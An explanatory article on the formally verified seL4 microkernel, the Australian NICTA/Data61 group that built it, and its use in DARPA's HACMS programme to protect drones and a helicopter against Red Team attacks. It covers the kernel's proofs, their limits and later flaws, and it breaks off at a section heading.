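# The seL4 microkernel in DARPA's HACMS programme, and the Australian group that built it

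## What were HACMS and seL4, and who built them?

In February 2017, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, flew a course autonomously near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious software attacked its mission computer from inside. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attack took over some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

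The mission computer ran seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. A research group at NICTA, then Australia's national centre for information technology research, completed that proof in 2009. Between 2012 and 2017, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid to put the kernel into drones, the helicopter and ground vehicles under its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme.

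### Kernels and microkernels

The kernel of an operating system is the software that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with access to all memory and every device. Applications run in an unprivileged mode and reach the hardware only through the kernel. Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*, call the kernel the most dangerous part of a system, because nothing beneath it can limit the damage from a mistake. An attacker who takes over a photo viewer gets whatever the photo viewer could reach, but one who takes over the kernel can read and change every program on the machine, including the security software, because the kernel controls the memory they run in.

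Linux has a monolithic kernel, which means its device drivers, file systems and network code all run in privileged mode. It has millions of lines of code, and a bug in a WiFi driver can give an attacker control of the entire computer. A microkernel contains only the code that must run in privileged mode. In seL4, that code handles memory protection, threads (the parts of a program that run separately), message passing, and control over which programs may use which resources. Drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs, without the privileged access that would let a faulty one damage the others. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *seL4* that the kernel they verified has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler.

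This design makes the system slower. An application on Linux reads a file by calling the kernel, whereas on a microkernel it exchanges messages with a separate file server, and every message passes through the kernel. Early microkernels were so slow at this that some researchers thought the problem could not be fixed. Jochen Liedtke showed in 1993 that it could, with L4, a microkernel that passed messages 10 to 20 times faster than its contemporaries, according to seL4's *History*. seL4 is a later member of the L4 family.

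### Capabilities, trusted code and proof

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a reference to some object in the kernel together with the rights its holder has over that object. One thread cannot stop another, for instance, unless it holds a capability to the other thread. A camera driver whose only link to the navigation program is a right to send it messages can send messages, and cannot read or alter the navigation program's memory. The kernel keeps the capabilities in its own storage and gives programs only a handle to them, which prevents forgery.

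The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a particular security property to hold. If the property is that a drone obeys only its own ground station, the trusted computing base includes the kernel and the component that authenticates incoming messages. It excludes the camera software, as long as the kernel isolates that software from everything else. If the drone ran all its programs on Linux, the camera driver would run inside the kernel, so the designers would have to trust it too.

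Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that software meets a written specification. For a routine that should return the larger of two numbers, a tester might try a few hundred pairs and hope the rest behave alike, but a proof covers every pair. In 2009 the NICTA group completed such a proof for a whole kernel, using a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL to check it. They proved functional correctness, which means that the kernel's code can do only what the specification allows.

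### The group at NICTA

Researchers had tried to verify operating systems before, with little success, as Heiser (2008) describes in *Operating System Verification for Real Use*. A secure Unix project at UCLA had finished about 90% of its specifications and 20% of its proofs about the code by 1980. PSOS ran from 1973 to 1983 and completed no proofs about code. A kernel named KIT was fully verified in 1987, but it had roughly a hundred lines of assembly and ran on an idealised machine.

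Gernot Heiser, a professor of operating systems at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) who led the NICTA group, wanted a verified kernel that people would use. In 2004 he and a colleague, Kevin Elphinstone, teamed up with Gerwin Klein, a specialist in formal proof, with the target of building a verified microkernel no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the day. The limit mattered because a slow kernel, however correct, would not have been used outside the laboratory. The existing L4 kernel was fast, and the group hoped it was ready for commercial use, but the way it managed its own memory and other resources broke the isolation between programs. So the group had to design a new kernel and prove it correct at the same time.

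Elphinstone led the design. Klein led the proof, drew up the project plan, and built a team of up to ten people across two cities. With the work split this way, the programmers could have produced code that nobody could reason about, or the logicians could have proved things about a kernel that nobody would run. To avoid this, the group first wrote the kernel in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics that the proof team could turn the prototype into a formal model. The prototype also ran real programs on a simulator, which exposed awkward design choices early. The programmers wrote the fast version in C only after this. In 2008 Heiser estimated that the whole effort cost A$4–5 million.

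seL4's speed was close to the group's limit. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that a one-way message takes 227 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on an unverified commercial L4 kernel, a gap of about 10%. According to the project's own history, seL4 eventually became faster than the other L4 kernels.

June Andronick was working on the verification by 2008. She co-wrote the 2009 paper that reported the proof and was second author, after Klein, of the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2010. During HACMS she co-wrote work that extended proof beyond the kernel to the code that sets up a system at start-up and the code that connects its components. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) lists Heiser as a research group leader at NICTA in July 2014, Klein as a senior principal researcher and Andronick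 as a senior researcher. Their group was fairly large for academic work of this kind. *Formally-Verified OS Kernel* (Heiser, 2010) counts 14 researchers with doctorates, 10 graduate researchers and 7 engineers. The group is now called Trustworthy Systems.

### Why DARPA wanted this kernel

On 21 February 2012 Kathleen Fisher, the DARPA programme manager who started HACMS, briefed prospective bidders in Arlington, Virginia. The slides, DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), criticised ordinary computer security. Virus scanners and software patches deal with attacks that somebody has already seen. They suit vehicles and industrial equipment poorly, because a patch there may require lengthy re-testing or even a recall. By Fisher's figure, a third of known vulnerabilities were in security software itself.

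The alternative was to build software without the exploitable bugs. Computer scientists had promised this for decades, so Fisher needed evidence that it had become feasible, and seL4 was part of that evidence. The slides listed it among verified systems, next to CompCert, a C compiler proved correct. The other verified kernels and hypervisors on the list had 1,500 lines or fewer, while seL4 had about 9,000. Fisher also quoted Klein on how later projects could reuse the proof tools developed in earlier ones. She pointed as well to the progress of SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a long logical formula true and do much of the routine work in automated proof. The best solver's time on one set of 80 problems had fallen from 1,000 seconds in 2002 to 40 in 2010.

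Five years later, Fisher and colleagues wrote that the existence of seL4 and CompCert had been "crucial" to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. This is the recollection of people who ran the programme, but the 2012 slides support it.

There was also a practical reason to verify the kernel. Nobody could verify all the software on a helicopter, and Fisher and colleagues doubted that anyone ever would, but engineers could verify the part on which the rest depends. If the kernel reliably keeps programs apart, a vehicle can run a stock copy of Linux, with all its unknown bugs, beside a small amount of carefully built code that does the critical work. Without such a kernel, a proof about the critical code would give little assurance, since a bug in the camera software could still let an attacker overwrite that code.

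DARPA first described a programme that emphasised synthesis. According to its page *HACMS*, a tool would take a formal specification and generate both the code and a proof that the code was correct. The programme departed somewhat from that description by using seL4, a finished component that people had written and verified by hand.

### How DARPA organised the programme

DARPA defined the goal as technology for building "high-assurance cyber-physical systems", meaning computer-controlled machines whose software is functionally correct and satisfies suitable safety and security properties. It issued the call for proposals, *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), two days after the Arlington briefing, and work began in August 2012. Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards served as programme managers. Launchbury coined the phrase "seismic security retrofit" for strengthening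 an existing vehicle's software from underneath, as builders strengthen houses in earthquake zones.

The work ran in three 18-month phases. *The seL4 Microkernel and its Use in Critical Systems* (Heiser, 2016) gives their dates.

| Phase | Dates | Main work on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2012 to January 2014 | A simplified high-assurance quadcopter, without seL4 |
| 2 | February 2014 to July 2015 | A second computer on the quadcopter, running seL4 with unverified Linux software on top; similar changes to the helicopter |
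| 3 | August 2015 to January 2017 | Further hardening, and transfer of the technology to military vehicles |

The programme overran this timetable by a few months. The February 2017 flight came after the nominal end of Phase 3, and the final demonstration took place in Sterling, Virginia, that April. The University of Minnesota's funding record, *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Mod*, lists 28 April 2017 as the end date of the air project.

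DARPA divided the builders into an air team and a ground team. Each team worked on two vehicles, an open research vehicle on which everyone could try out ideas and a restricted one to which specialists then applied whatever had worked. The air team had a modified commercial quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird. The ground team, under the research company HRL, had a small US Army robot and a heavy Army transport truck. The Australian group worked on both teams, as Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* records, but it did not announce seL4's use on ground vehicles until November 2015, well after the kernel had flown.

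A separate Red Team attacked what the builders made. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) describes the members' roles. Draper, a not-for-profit engineering laboratory, led the team. The security firm Assured Information Security did the penetration testing (simulated attacks), and Oxford University contributed tools for finding flaws by mathematical analysis. The team assessed the vehicles before the builders changed anything and again at the end of each phase, and gave the builders its findings.

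### The air team's partners and money

The air team named its project SMACCM, for Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, announced in September 2012 that it was the prime contractor, as Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for UAV cyber security programme* reported. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, explain how the pieces fitted together:

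- Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota worked on the architecture, the plan of which components a vehicle's software has and how they connect. Their tool AGREE takes a statement of what each component assumes and guarantees, and tries to prove from these that the whole system behaves as required. The team used it to check the helicopter's rules for deciding which ground station may give which commands. A companion tool, Resolute, assembles the argument that a design is secure and updates it when the design changes.
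- Galois, a software company, created Ivory, a programming language that rules out the memory errors on which many attacks depend. Its engineers used Ivory to rewrite the quadcopter's flight-control software.
- Boeing supplied the helicopter, and Boeing's own engineers did most of the re-engineering. This counts for something as evidence, since they were not specialists in formal proof.
- NICTA supplied the operating-system layer. That meant seL4 for the mission computers, which handle communications and payload; a smaller system named eChronos for the quadcopter's flight computer, which does the actual flying; and CAmkES, a framework that turns a diagram of parts and connections into a running seL4 system.

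Trustworthy Systems puts the air project at US$18 million over four and a half years. That sum covers all five partners, and no breakdown appears to be public, so NICTA's share is unknown. The Australians' own paper on the work credits the same DARPA contract number as the air team's joint paper, so NICTA probably received its money through Rockwell Collins, as Minnesota did.

### From NICTA to Data61

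NICTA ceased to be a separate organisation during the programme. It had lost funding, and some of its managers hoped that private investment would replace it. The CSIRO Staff Association's *Data61 transfer complete* (2016) describes how that hope faded. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, then NICTA's chief executive, argued that no research organisation anywhere is funded entirely by outside money. By April 2015 NICTA and CSIRO, the federal government's research organisation, had published plans to combine NICTA with CSIRO's Digital Productivity unit.

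Accounts date the merger to either 2015 or 2016. The government announced it in late August 2015, along with the new name, Data61, and GovTechReview's *CSIRO Digital Productivity and NICTA to merge* (2015) reported it on 28 August. But iTnews' *NICTA no more as CSIRO takes over* explained that NICTA would remain a separate legal entity until at least 1 July 2016 for funding purposes. The integration formally took effect on that date, according to CSIRO's annual report (2016) and the Australian Government's directory entry, *National ICT Australia Limited*. In practice the change came sooner, and Heiser was already lecturing under the Data61 name in February 2016.

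The announcement came in the first month of HACMS's Phase 3. CSIRO had signalled that as many as 200 of NICTA's 350 staff could lose their jobs, according to iTnews. The seL4 group survived, finished its part of the programme, and stayed at Data61 until 2021. The air team's final report came out in September 2017 as a Data61 technical report.

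## What do the seL4 proofs guarantee, and what did HACMS add to them?

The central seL4 proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel. The abstract specification states what each operation does. The executable specification, which a tool translated from the Haskell prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code is the program that engineers compile and run. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) calls the relation between these descriptions refinement, which means that the less detailed description allows every behaviour of the more detailed one.

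For example, the 2009 abstract specification let the kernel schedule any thread that was ready to run, while the C code searches a set of queues for a thread with the highest priority. This satisfies the specification, but so would choosing a thread with the lowest priority. The functional correctness proof therefore guarantees only what the specification requires, which is one reason the group went on to prove security properties of the specification itself.

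To prove refinement, the group compared two descriptions of the kernel, one more detailed than the other. For each way of entering the kernel, such as a system call or an interrupt, they started both descriptions in matching states and showed that for every step the more detailed one could take, the other allowed a step that left the two matching again. This needed many facts about the kernel's data, for example that the records of two threads never overlap in memory. Overrunning a buffer or dereferencing a null pointer would make the C code do something the specification doesn't allow, so the proof rules out both. It also rules out kernel calls that never finish.

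Isabelle lets users postpone a proof by writing "sorry" in its place. The group removed the last "sorry" from the functional correctness proof on 29 July 2009, according to seL4's news page.

### What the proof cost

The proof took far more work than the kernel did. The group measured the work in person-years, each equal to one person working for a year.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | about 2 |
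| The functional correctness proof of 2009 | about 11 |
| General proof tools and libraries built along the way | about 9 |
| All proofs specific to seL4, up to 2018 (including the 11 above) | 18 |

Two published totals of 20 person-years count different work. The group's 2010 article *seL4* counts 11 for the proof itself and 9 for tools. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* counts 2 for the kernel and 18 for the proofs, and leaves out the tools. It compares that total with the six person-years spent on L4Ka::Pistachio, an unverified L4 kernel of similar size, and concludes that verified software took 3.3 times as much effort. With the tools included, the multiple would be nearly five. Later projects can reuse the tools, so the lower multiple is the better guide to how much effort a second kernel might take.

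The 2009 proof ran to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Klein and colleagues report that by 2014 the proofs and specifications together had reached 480,000 lines, or roughly 50 for every line of C. Much of the growth came from later theorems, which took significantly less effort than the first because the group could reason about the short abstract specification and use refinement to extend the results to the code. The group also had to keep all of it up to date, since changing the kernel can break the proofs.

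### From C code to binary code

A processor runs the binary code that a compiler makes from the C. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler and the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program, worked correctly. But compilers have bugs. The release notes for seL4 16.0.0, for instance, record a fix for a system call that version 14.2 of GCC, a widely used compiler, miscompiled for one type of processor.

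One way to drop that assumption is to use a verified compiler such as CompCert. The seL4 group instead kept an ordinary compiler and checked its output, a method called translation validation. They began with a formal model of the Arm processor, developed at Cambridge, that defines what each machine instruction does. Their tools use this model to derive a mathematical description of the compiled kernel. The tools then compare that description with the meaning of the C code and pass the resulting logical questions to SMT solvers, automatic provers that can also handle arithmetic. If every comparison succeeds, that binary refines the C code, whatever bugs the compiler may have.

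The result appeared in 2013. It also relies on the outside solvers and a second proof assistant, HOL4, so it is not strictly a single theorem inside Isabelle. This gives weaker assurance than the rest of the chain, but much stronger assurance than trusting the compiler.

The group also proved that the hand-optimised code for handling the most common messages is correct, so the kernel does not rely on unverified code for its speed. An automatic analysis of the kernel's binary, published in 2011, gives an upper limit on how long each system call can take. Real-time systems need this limit because a vehicle can crash if its software responds too late, even if the response is correct.

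### What component A can do to component B

Functional correctness alone does not show that the kernel keeps programs apart, because a specification could permit a harmful operation and the code could implement it correctly. The security proofs address this by starting from an access-control policy, which lists the components and what each may do to the others.

Suppose a system has two components, A and B, and A may only send messages to B. In seL4, a message passes through a kernel object called an endpoint. A holds a capability to send to the endpoint, B holds one to receive from it, and neither can access the other's memory. An attacker then takes over A and can make any system call, in any order, with any arguments.

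The first property, authority confinement, guarantees that, for a suitable policy, no component can ever gain more authority than the policy allows, even though programs can create objects and pass capabilities to one another as the system runs. For example, if the policy doesn't let A write to B's memory, A can never acquire that right. An engineer can therefore reason about the policy, which fits on a page, without tracing every capability through every future state.

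Integrity limits what A can change with the rights it has. In this case, which *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* works through, A can alter only its own state, B's message buffer and the state of B's thread, for instance by waking B when a message arrives. However, if B mishandles a malformed message, A may still be able to exploit the bug and make B misuse whatever rights B has. The kernel proof leaves this risk in B's code, which a developer can keep small and check carefully.

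Confidentiality concerns what a component can learn. A cannot read B's memory, but it may learn when B collects its message, because the kernel does not store ordinary messages and a sender may have to wait until the receiver is ready. An information-flow policy has to count this as a flow from B to A, even though the arrow in the designer's diagram points only from A to B. If B must reveal nothing to A, the designer needs another kind of connection, such as shared memory that A can write and B can only read.

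The group proved a theorem called intransitive noninterference. "Noninterference" means that one component's activity cannot affect what another can observe, except where the policy allows it. "Intransitive" means that permission does not pass along a chain. If A may inform B and B may inform C, A still may not inform C directly. This suits a component that encrypts data, where secrets may flow in and encrypted messages may flow out to a radio, but secrets may not bypass the component.

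Confidentiality was harder to prove than integrity. A specification that lets the scheduler pick any ready thread also permits a scheduler whose choice depends on a secret, and a program could learn the secret by watching when it gets to run. The group had to remove such freedom from the specification before it could prove confidentiality. The confidentiality theorem also places stronger restrictions on how a system is set up than the integrity theorem does. For example, the processor must switch between isolated groups of components on a fixed timetable.

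### What the group added between 2012 and 2017

Much of the work on these proofs predates HACMS, although *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* presents its subject as technology developed under the programme. The functional correctness proof dates from 2009, and the proof of integrity and authority confinement appeared in 2011. The information-flow proof and the binary validation both appeared in 2013, less than 18 months after HACMS began, and given their size, they were probably well advanced before any DARPA money arrived. The funding note at the front of Klein and colleagues' 2014 article, which covers all these proofs, names the Australian Government and the Australian Research Council but not DARPA.

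The programme's clearer contribution was connecting the kernel proofs to systems that engineers could build. A mission computer of the kind used in HACMS has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one misplaced capability can break the isolation between components. The integrity theorem applies to whatever policy the system actually has, so if a programmer mistakenly gives component A access to component B's memory, seL4 will allow that access.

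CAmkES, the component framework, and capDL, a language for listing which program holds which capability, existed before HACMS. Together they turn the diagram of A and B into a running system in four steps:

1. The engineer describes the two components and the connection between them in CAmkES.
2. CAmkES generates the "glue code" that packs A's request into a message, sends it and unpacks it for B. It uses endpoints for calls between components, shared memory for bulk data and notifications for simple signals.
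3. CAmkES also generates a capDL description of the starting state. For this example, the description gives A a capability to send to the endpoint and B a capability to receive from it, and lists every other object the system needs.
4. When the machine starts, a program called the initialiser reads the description, creates the objects and hands out the capabilities.

During the HACMS years the group added proofs to these steps. CAmkES now produced Isabelle proofs along with the glue code. One generated theorem states that when component A calls a function that component B provides, the call behaves as if the function were part of A. Developers can use that theorem to prove things about their own code without looking at the glue code. A second generated proof shows that the capDL description correctly implements the CAmkES diagram.

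The group also proved that the initialiser reaches the state specified in the description. This 2013 result links the diagram to the security theorems, which assume that the system starts in a state matching its policy. But the proof covers a formal model of the initialiser, so the program that runs could still differ from it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the tools did not yet give an overall proof of a system's security.

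eChronos belongs to HACMS more plainly, since NICTA supplied it for the quadcopter's flight computer. It is a real-time operating system for small processors that lack the memory protection seL4 needs, so it cannot isolate a faulty program from the rest. The verification had a different aim: to prove that the task running is always the most urgent one that is ready. The difficulty was interrupts. seL4 mostly runs with them switched off, so the proof can treat each kernel call as a single uninterrupted step. eChronos leaves them on even while it is choosing the next task, to respond faster, and the proof had to consider an interrupt at almost every point. The group proved the property for a formal model of the system and did not carry it down to binary code as they had for seL4.

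The same group developed Cogent, a restricted programming language for system components such as file systems, in the same years, but it is unclear how much of the work HACMS funded. The kernel's proof does not cover these components. A Cogent compiler takes the programmer's code and produces C, a mathematical description of what the code does, and a proof that the two agree. People then prove further properties from the description, which is much easier than working from C. The group wrote two Linux file systems this way and verified some operations of one of them. Of all this work, Cogent is the closest to DARPA's first idea for HACMS, a tool that generates code together with its proof.

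### What the proofs take for granted

A downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily verified, because the proofs hold only for particular combinations of processor and settings. Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* makes this point to the kernel's users. According to seL4's release history, some verified versions have proofs of functional correctness alone, some also have integrity proofs, and others have information-flow proofs as well. For example, the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed the confidentiality proof for the 64-bit Arm version only in August 2026.

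In 2018 the full set of proofs held only for the 32-bit ARMv7 processor family. Only functional correctness had been proved for the kernel with that family's hypervisor extensions switched on, which let it host a complete operating system such as Linux. In that configuration, the kernel's C code was proved to match its specification, but there was no finished proof of integrity or confidentiality.

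Even a verified configuration rests on assumptions. The processor must behave as its manual describes. The group also assumed that the kernel's few hundred lines of assembly and the boot code that runs before the kernel is ready were correct. seL4's list of known caveats also includes the management of caches, which hold copies of recently used data close to the processor, and of a similar store for address translations. Devices that write directly to memory can bypass the kernel's protection unless other hardware restricts them.

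The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels. If components A and B share a cache, B's activity can push A's data out of it. A's next read then takes longer, so A can infer something about what B was doing. This information reaches A through a channel that the kernel's specification does not describe. The proof does cover storage channels, in which one program leaves a trace in the kernel's own data that another can detect.

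### Flaws found in recent releases

The November 2025 release notes for seL4 version 14.0.0 (seL4, 2025) describe a bug that could crash the kernel on x86 processors when it hosted virtual machines. The bug had existed since version 4.0.0, but only in configurations the proofs did not cover.

Version 16.0.0, released on 22 July 2026, fixed a critical flaw on 32-bit Arm processors. The kernel could crash because it carried out a cache operation on memory without checking that the memory was still in use. According to the seL4 (2026) release notes, the flaw was present in all earlier versions and also affected verified configurations, because the proofs had assumed that cache operations were correct. A second flaw, of medium severity, involved context switching, in which the kernel saves one thread's register values and loads another's. A value in one register could carry over from one guest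 operating system to another. This flaw also affected verified configurations, for the same reason.

Neither flaw contradicts a theorem, but such flaws can still crash a machine. The most dangerous flaw fixed in the release was in unverified code for x86 processors. It let a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that managed it, run its own instructions inside the kernel. Proofcraft's work to extend the proofs to new configurations revealed some of the other bugs.

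The crash did not affect kernels running in hypervisor mode, and systems built with CAmkES do not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger it. It is therefore not evidence that anyone could have brought down a HACMS vehicle.

The developers then looked for similar problems by auditing the code that the proofs do not cover, including the unproved parts of verified configurations. Version 17.0.0 followed between late August and the end of October 2026, with further security fixes. In its announcement, the seL4 project thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues but did not explain how Anthropic had found them.

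## How did seL4 protect the HACMS vehicles, and what did the attacks test?

The Red Team began by attacking the vehicles as their makers had built them. It had six weeks and access to the source code and documentation. Trustworthy Systems records that by February 2013 the team had taken control of every research vehicle in the programme. On the quadcopter, the attackers connected to the aircraft in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew it themselves. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, because the maker of a hobby drone probably worries less about strangers taking over the aircraft than about owners losing control of it.

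According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the Unmanned Little Bird was immune to such attacks. The Red Team broke into it within an hour and could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. Cofer and colleagues blame the break-in on configuration mistakes and memory errors involving components from other companies.

The builders assumed that an attacker would know the design and all the source code but could not touch the vehicle. Remote attacks mattered most because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once. The builders did not try to stop someone who had stolen an authorised operator's identity, because a military drone must obey its operator even when ordered to crash. They also could not prevent jamming, which needs only a strong enough radio transmitter.

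### Two computers on each aircraft

The quadcopter was a modified 3D Robotics IRIS+. Its flight computer ran eChronos, and seL4 ran only on the mission computer, which the team mounted on top of the aircraft in Phase 2.

On the helicopter, too, only the mission computer ran seL4. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system without a correctness proof, because its hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues call this "not optimal" but acceptable, since the flight computer had contact with the outside world only through the mission computer.

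The quadcopter's mission computer shows how the protection worked. A radio component exchanged encrypted messages with the ground station. A crypto component decrypted them and checked that they came from the real operator, and a driver passed the approved commands to the flight computer. The camera software and an insecure WiFi link ran separately, in a virtual machine with its own copy of Linux.

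seL4 allowed only the connections in this design. The Linux machine could send messages to the crypto component, but it could not read that component's memory, where the keys were, and it had no direct connection to the flight computer. The design therefore kept out unauthorised commands as long as the kernel enforced these boundaries and the crypto component worked correctly.

### How Boeing rebuilt the helicopter's software

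The helicopter's mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ as a single application on Linux, so a flaw in one part could expose everything else. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes, in simplified form, how the engineers changed it:

1. They put the existing software, Linux included, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, since an attacker who got into the virtual machine still had all of it, but it made the later steps possible.
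2. They split the software up. The ground-station software and the camera-based navigation each got a virtual machine, and a separate component gave both of them access to the network. The engineers kept the links between the parts as narrow as they could, to limit what one part could do to another.
3. They rewrote the critical software to run directly on seL4, without Linux. This covered the ground-station link, the cryptography and the mission manager, which handles the flight plan. They left the camera software in its virtual machine, because they judged that the benefit of rewriting it would not justify the effort.
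4. They assessed the whole system by asking what an attacker could do with each component. The network component, for instance, was ordinary C code that might contain bugs. An attacker who took it over could alter or inject packets, but could not forge a command, because the crypto component would reject it.

The engineers wrote the critical components in Ivory, a language embedded in Haskell that compiles to C. Ivory has no pointer arithmetic or null pointers, every array has a fixed length, and programs cannot allocate heap memory while running. These restrictions stop a malformed message from overwriting adjacent memory, but they do not prevent logic errors, such as turning left instead of right.

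According to Cofer and colleagues, the Boeing engineers who did this work came from both the company's defence business and its research arm, and had some support from the researchers. A tool called Trusted Build generated the connecting code and the configuration from a model of the architecture. The team had not verified most of Trusted Build.

### What a compromised camera can do

An attacker with full control of the camera's virtual machine on the rebuilt helicopter can falsify the video, crash Linux, disable the camera or send false data to the mission manager. They cannot read the encryption keys or change the mission manager's memory, because seL4 gives the virtual machine no access to either. They also cannot send commands directly to the flight computer.

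This matters because the camera can help to steer the helicopter. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, explains that the camera can lock onto a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that point. A hostile camera could supply the wrong coordinates, so the mission manager has to check the camera's data. The kernel's proofs do not cover that check. The mission manager can easily reject a message of the wrong length, but it would be much harder to detect a false position that is believable and only a kilometre away.

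In Phase 3 the team added a geofence, a program that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues report that the helicopter's geofence had been proved correct and that seL4 protected it from tampering. A hostile camera might still mislead the helicopter within that area.

### The attacks on the rebuilt aircraft

| Date | Vehicle | Attackers' access | Result |
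|---|---|---|---|
| Winter of 2013–14 | Quadcopter, before it had seL4 | Source code and documents, remote attacks only | No break-in after six weeks |
| Summer 2015 | Quadcopter and helicopter | Source code, documents and administrator rights in the Linux virtual machine | No remote break-in and no escape from the virtual machine after six weeks |
| February 2017 | Helicopter in flight | Source code, documents, all external communication and administrator rights in the camera's virtual machine | Some subsystems compromised, safe flight unaffected |
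| August 2021 | Quadcopter, disabled so that it could not fly | Open to visitors at the DEF CON hacker convention | Nobody took control |

The 2013–14 test is evidence for Ivory and the team's design, but not for seL4. The team had rewritten about 80,000 lines of the quadcopter's software by then, and a penetration tester at DARPA said the result was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

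The 2015 tests were more demanding because the Red Team started with administrator rights in the Linux virtual machine. It could run any code there, as if it had already found a flaw in the camera software. During one quadcopter flight, it attacked from the virtual machine and destroyed the vision application, but everything needed for flight kept working. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software. Heiser told Computerworld that the team had "basically stopped" the testers from compromising the helicopter.

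In Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), Fisher said a machine-checked proof had already ruled out an escape from the virtual machine: "It's consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check."

However, the theorem probably did not apply to the kernel on either aircraft. The quadcopter's mission computer had a 32-bit Arm processor and hosted Linux, so it would have needed the hypervisor configuration, which had no isolation proof. Heiser and colleagues date even that configuration's functional correctness proof to 2017. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor, and Boeing presumably kept to x86 at least while it ran the old software unchanged. The group finished its functional correctness proof for 64-bit x86 in 2018, after HACMS had ended.

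Much of the kernel's C code is the same on every processor, so the existing Arm proofs still gave some reason for confidence. But if this reading is right, the Red Team was attacking kernels that nobody had fully proved secure, so its failure to break out is more informative than Fisher's remark suggests.

On the February 2017 flight, the helicopter was attacked through a USB device and through the camera. The USB device, plugged in where the helicopter normally stores its flight data, carried a virus into the data-logging software. In the old software, the virus spread from there to the camera controls and stowed the camera, so the helicopter had to abandon its mission. In the rebuilt software, the logger and the camera had separate virtual machines, and the virus could not leave the logger.

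The camera attack simulated a supplier delivering a camera with malicious software already installed. That software tried to divert the helicopter into forbidden airspace but failed.

DARPA cites its willingness to risk the lives of two test pilots on this flight as proof of its confidence. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot, who never touched the controls. Cofer and colleagues add that the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system, so the risk was smaller than DARPA's account implies.

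The team also demonstrated the same attacks on protected and unprotected versions of the quadcopter. On the unprotected one, the attackers got in over WiFi, exploited a memory error in the camera software, replaced the encryption keys with their own and took control away from the ground station. On the protected one, they could only interfere with the camera. The unprotected test confirmed that the attack worked without the protections.

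DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON in Las Vegas on 6 August 2021. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, hackers could crash the camera software or its whole virtual machine, and the ground controllers could then restart it remotely. Gernot Heiser (2021) told the seL4 mailing list that the kernel had "defeated the hackers comprehensively". The event is weaker evidence than the 2015 tests because the magazine doesn't report how many people tried or how long they had, whereas the Red Team were professionals who had six weeks.

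### The ground vehicles

Far less is public about the ground vehicles. The small robot was the Army's GVR-Bot, and the truck was a Heavy Equipment Transporter with a self-driving kit. According to Trustworthy Systems, seL4-based software replaced or ran alongside the existing systems on both. The ground team also developed tools to help non-specialists combine trusted and untrusted code, and to generate much of the trusted code automatically.

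Assured Information Security analysed the truck for the Red Team, and the final demonstration in April 2017 included it. There appears to be no public account of its tests as detailed as the helicopter's. In the clearest published result, Draper Laboratory reports a way to make one of the ground vehicles crash into obstacles, because the designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Draper does not say which vehicle. Isolating programs from each other does not protect against this kind of mistake.

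### Flaws that remained

DARPA writes that nobody has hacked the system to this day, and Cofer and colleagues report that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. However, in the Red Team's final report, Draper credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack but says that vulnerabilities remained in the final vehicles.

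One of them allowed an aircraft to violate its geofence. Draper classes this as a weakness in the specification, meaning the specification did not match what people intuitively wanted from the system. If the aircraft was the helicopter, this was the geofence that Fisher and colleagues describe as proved correct. DARPA (2025) has since claimed that a proof that software does only what it should "implies someone cannot hack it". That is too strong, because someone first has to correctly write down what the software should do.

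Draper also found weaknesses in the vehicles' communications, many aspects of which the programme had ruled out of scope early on. The testers also found a replay attack by hand, in code written with Ivory and its companion library, Tower. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and sends it again later, which memory safety does not prevent.

People also misused the verification tools. Non-specialists could overestimate the guarantees the tools gave and so build an insecure system. This weakens Boeing's success as evidence that non-specialists can use the tools safely, although Draper does not say which team made such mistakes.

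None of these findings involved a breach of the kernel's isolation. Cofer and colleagues quote the Red Team as reporting no memory corruption or isolation failures in the formally verified components it assessed at the end. The tests therefore support the claim that the design kept attacks contained, but they do not show that the vehicles were free of flaws.

### How far the evidence goes

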